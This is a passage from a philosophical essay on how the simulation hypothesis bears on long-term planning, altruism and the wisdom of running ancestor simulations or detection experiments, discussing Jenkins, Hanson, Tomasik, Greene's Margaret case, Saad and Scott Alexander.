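Jenkins concludes that planning beyond about 2050 is futile. That might follow if termination at that date were certain, but he calls it only likely. If the probability that the simulators will end our world then is p, a plan that would otherwise bring benefits worth V after that date has an expected benefit of (1 − p)V. Even if p is 90%, the plan keeps a tenth of its value, which is enough to justify some plans. Leaving aside other reasons for discounting, someone who can give up $1,000 now for $3,000 after the date should do so as long as p is below two-thirds.

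If the spread of simulation technology prompts termination, some long-range plans become more valuable. Thomas calls Jenkins's reasoning highly speculative, but thinks it may deserve to be taken seriously if there is a good argument that we are simulated. He notes that people in a simulation might reduce the risk by restricting technological progress. Such a policy would need decades of preparation, and later generations would have to maintain it.

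Five years before Jenkins's paper, the economist Robin Hanson had published a better argument for favoring the near term, one that doesn't depend on a termination date. *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson 2001) holds that we should consider a decision's consequences in every world we might be living in, weighted by how probable each world is. If few simulations run through the whole of human history, a simulated world is more likely to end soon than one that is not simulated. So, other things being equal, we should care less about the future and "live more for today", even if we have little idea how long a typical simulation lasts.

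Hanson imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, made so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation might run for a single night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. Someone who knew they lived in it would have little reason to save for retirement or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because it would end before they retired and would not include Ethiopia. We know nothing so specific about our own situation, and Hanson claims only that the possibilities, taken together, give us less reason to save for the future or help distant people.

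How much they should influence us depends on the probabilities, and some of his other advice supports the opposite conclusion. He suggests that simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own recorded past. That past produced rich and powerful descendants, so we should want our world to look as though it will do the same. A society that gave up long-range planning would look much less likely to produce them.

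### Many short-lived copies

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about reducing suffering, adds a consideration that discounting leaves out. If there are many short-lived copies of us, our near-term good deeds happen many times over. His *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) addresses altruists who believe that effects on the next few billion years matter astronomically more than effects on anyone alive now. He asks you to think of yourself as all your copies at once, simulated and unsimulated. You do not cause the other copies to act, but they run the same decision process, so they decide as you do.

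Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average civilization's computers will produce in the far future. Let F be the fraction of N that goes into simulating planets at our stage of development. On some simplifying assumptions, there are then NF/E simulated Earths for every unsimulated one. An act aimed at the near term helps on all of them, so its total value S is proportional to E + NF. An act aimed at the far future pays off only on the unsimulated Earth, because the simulations end too soon. Its value L is proportional to N·T·D, where T measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing it at all. Dividing one by the other gives:

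L/S = T·D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik suggests that E/N may be below 10^−30. He sets T at 10^4, because some future experiences could be extremely intense, and D at 10^−3, because we are bad at predicting distant effects and later generations may undo our work. If nobody runs simulations, F is zero and the ratio is at least 10^31. He estimates F at 10^−6, which lowers the ratio to 10^7. A bigger future then doesn't raise the ratio much, because it also contains more copies of us.

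Helping the far future still comes out ahead by a factor of ten million, and Tomasik concludes only that its advocates have greatly overstated its advantage. With his values for T and D, near-term help could not come out ahead even if every future computer only simulated planets like ours. But he notes that T would be closer to 1 if most simulations served scientific or historical research. With T at 1 and D unchanged, near-term help comes out ahead once F exceeds one in a thousand.

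The calculation holds even with little confidence in the simulation hypothesis. If there is only a 1% chance that F is as high as Tomasik's estimate, the ratio rises to about 10^9, still far below 10^31. But the calculation does require most simulations of our period to be short. Tomasik expects this partly because many companies and computer processes last a short time and a few last a long time. He also quotes Jenkins's calculation that if every simulation ran a million simulations of its own, the sixteenth generation would contain 10^96 simulations. That is 10,000 times the number of bits that the physicist Seth Lloyd thought the universe could supply.

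Tomasik's figures also count against Jenkins's claim about futility. They imply about 10^24 short-lived simulated Earths for every unsimulated one. Termination would then be almost certain for any particular copy of us, but plans for the far future still do better than short-term ones, because even a tiny chance of surviving can justify a plan if enough depends on it. This argument doesn't support saving for one's own old age, because the possible gain is too small to make up for such a tiny chance.

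### Margaret's decision

Greene concludes instead that we should not run ancestor simulations. He begins with a hypothetical computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past, varying the starting conditions and chance events. Each simulation takes a few seconds, but the Margaret inside cannot tell it from unsimulated life. To prevent unlimited nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which Margaret chooses to run such simulations herself. It lets every other simulated Margaret live out a natural lifespan. Margaret would find the results immensely rewarding, but she knows that if she is already in a simulation, running the program will end her life.

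Greene assigns these values to the possible outcomes:

| | Margaret is unsimulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

He has deliberately made the results as good as termination is bad, which is unrealistically favorable to running the program.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Margaret and her simulated counterparts have the same reasons for and against running the program, so she should expect them to choose alike. Suppose for simplicity that the program runs only 1,000 simulations. If all the Margarets run it, only one in 1,001 of them is unsimulated. The expected value of running it is then 1/1,001 − 1,000/1,001, or about −0.998, while refraining is worth 0. Even if only 1% of the simulated Margarets made the same choice as the original,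 ten of them would run the program along with her, and running it would still be worth about −0.82.

Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome, gives a less settled answer. Margaret's choice cannot affect whether she is simulated, so the calculation uses q, her present probability that running the program would terminate her. Running it is worth (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. She should run it if q is below 0.5 and refrain if it is above 0.5.

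The probability that Margaret is simulated, q, depends on what she expects to do. Whether she is the original or a copy, the original Margaret must have finished the program. So she is almost certainly simulated unless the original decides not to run it. If she is 90% confident that she will run the program, she should be about equally confident that the original ran it and that she is simulated. Running it is then worth about −0.8, which gives her a reason to refrain. But once she is 90% confident that she will refrain, q falls to about 10%, and running the program is worth about +0.8. Greene applies the views of the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce to conclude that causal decision theory recommends neither option here.

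Greene thinks running the program is intuitively irrational. He compares the decision to the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, in which a man could kill all psychopaths by pressing a button but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Egan thinks the man clearly should not press it, and presents the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory.

The two theories differ less when the stakes are more realistic. If termination is L times as bad as the results are good, running the program is worth (1 − q) − qL, and the break-even probability is 1/(1 + L). To illustrate, if L is a million, Margaret should run the program only if her probability of termination is below about one in a million. A causal decision theorist would then see a reason to run the program only while almost perfectly certain of not running it.

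Greene's most surprising result is that Margaret's expecting not to run the program can give her reason to believe she is unsimulated. Suppose she has not yet finished it and expects to refrain for reasons the original Margaret would share, such as the wish not to risk termination. Then the original will refrain too, and nobody will simulate Margaret. She cannot use this belief to justify running the program, because the belief depends on her expecting to refrain, and any copy could reason the same way. If the reasoning carries over to whole civilizations, it is a new argument for Bostrom's second alternative. Posthumans might be keen to run ancestor simulations but almost never run them, because they are afraid of being terminated themselves.

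### From Margaret to us

Unlike Margaret, we do not know what rule our simulators, if we have any, would follow. Greene argues that this makes little difference, because it is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. He points to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose safety reviewers concluded that its collisions posed no threat. If they had found even a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, he says, the research should have continued only if its rewards were extreme and the physicists could show that no safer research would bring similar benefits.

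The rule is stringent but reasonable. With eight billion people alive, a 0.001% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. It is also hard to be confident that ancestor simulations pose less risk than that. Someone who puts the probability that we are simulated at 1%, and the probability that our simulators would respond to our ancestor simulations by terminating us at 1%, gets a risk of 0.01%, ten times higher.

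Our decision about whether to run simulations should depend on how much running them would increase the chance of termination. Refraining may also carry a risk, for instance if our simulators are studying how societies use simulation technology, or if, as Hanson suggests, they prefer worlds like their own past, which led to simulations. Running simulations still looks like the more dangerous choice because of the extra computing it requires, but the difference between the two risks could be far smaller than the total chance of termination.

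Termination might also be less bad than Greene assumes. A referee suggested that conscious life would continue outside our simulation, and perhaps in many similar ones. Greene replies that many cosmologists believe conscious life would also continue elsewhere if life on an unsimulated Earth ended, since there is probably a great deal of it. He compares the hope of a paradise after termination to speculative theology. If that paradise were as good as termination is bad, it would still have to follow about half the time to cancel the expected loss.

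Simulators who are unlike us cause more trouble for Greene's argument. They might not mind being terminated, or they might have reasoned badly, so we can infer little about their restraint from our own. Greene points out that this only strengthens the practical case for refraining, because we could no longer reassure ourselves that we are unsimulated. That seems right, but the same possibility weakens his other conclusion, that we should believe we live at the basement level. Suppose that 99% of 10,000 basement civilizations refrain and the other 100 simulate 1,000 civilizations each. There would then be 100,000 simulated civilizations and 10,000 unsimulated ones, and we would probably be simulated by one of the few that took the risk.

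Greene hopes that advanced civilizations would learn to prevent such risk-taking, as they must with nuclear weapons and destructive nanotechnology to survive. The comparison fails for a basement civilization, which nobody is simulating. It could destroy itself by being careless with nuclear weapons, but being careless with ancestor simulations would do it no harm. Its survival is therefore no evidence that it refrained from running them.

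Restraint would also have to extend to everyone with the technology, which the philosopher Bradford Saad thinks is unlikely. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he estimates a 60% or so probability that large-scale simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, provided technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do, he gives about a 5% chance that a universally enforced ban will keep people from running them on a large scale. He also gives a 40% chance that people will run them in large numbers without believing the inhabitants are conscious. Such people might never notice that they faced Margaret's choice.

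Bostrom and Greene hold that starting simulations of our own would be strong evidence that we are simulated. Thomas objects that most simulated worlds may contain no simulations. In his example, the unsimulated world creates 100 simulated worlds, each of these creates another 100, and the process stops. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. If we discovered that ours did contain some, we would be in one of the other 101, of which 100 are simulated. We would still probably be simulated, but the odds would have fallen from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

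The objection does not affect Margaret, because every simulated Margaret who finishes the program reaches the choice, and each is enough like the original for her decision to be evidence of what the original did. Our own decision would be comparable evidence only if our simulators were much like us. But Greene's advice to refrain requires only that the probability of termination be above the break-even point, whether or not the odds rise.

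Readers have often told Greene that his reasoning is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Greene replies that the Wager is vulnerable because its reward is infinite, so any rival god who might offer one, however improbable, can upset the calculation. The losses he warns of are finite, so remote possibilities count for little, and he supports the main possibility with evidence about how programmers and researchers behave now. He made this reply in defense of his warning about detection experiments, but intends it to cover simulation technology as well. He thinks Hanson's advice on pleasing the simulators has more in common with the Wager, although it doesn't involve infinite values either.

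This answers the charge as stated, but a milder version still applies. The larger the loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify forbidding an experiment, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance of termination from a one-in-a-billion chance. Greene's conclusion is stronger for people who think the simulation hypothesis is fairly probable than for those who rely only on the size of the loss.

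### Experiments to detect a simulation

Greene also warns against experiments that test whether we are simulated. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage had proposed checking high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simulation. Greene compares such tests to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A negative result would be very weak evidence that we are not in a simulation, since a good simulation would look normal. If we did find signs of a simulation, the discovery could change our history so much that the simulation became useless for research, and the simulators might then end it.

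In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post answering a New York Times article that makes this argument, Scott Alexander points out that simulators who could notice our discovery would also have noticed our plans for the experiment, and could fake the result. He adds that they have presumably run many other simulations that reached the same stage, and are unlikely to have destroyed them all instead of fixing the problem. This is persuasive about detection experiments, because a few measurements would be easy to fake, unlike the output of a nested simulation. Alexander calls the computing load of our own simulations "a more serious concern", but he expects superintelligent machines to advise us by the time it matters. Their advice may come too late, since such machines could themselves put a heavy load on the simulators' computers.

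Another reply to Greene is that the discovery might not spoil the simulation. People would still believe in trees and still have to deal with wars and climate change, so most of what historians want to study would go on much as before. A faulty experiment could also convince people in an unsimulated world that they were simulated, and researchers might want to know what would happen next. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated themselves would be particularly interested. Simulators could also be curious about what a society does once it begins to run simulations, so this reply bears on the risk from running them. That curiosity would give them a reason to provide the extra computing, but it would not reduce the amount needed.
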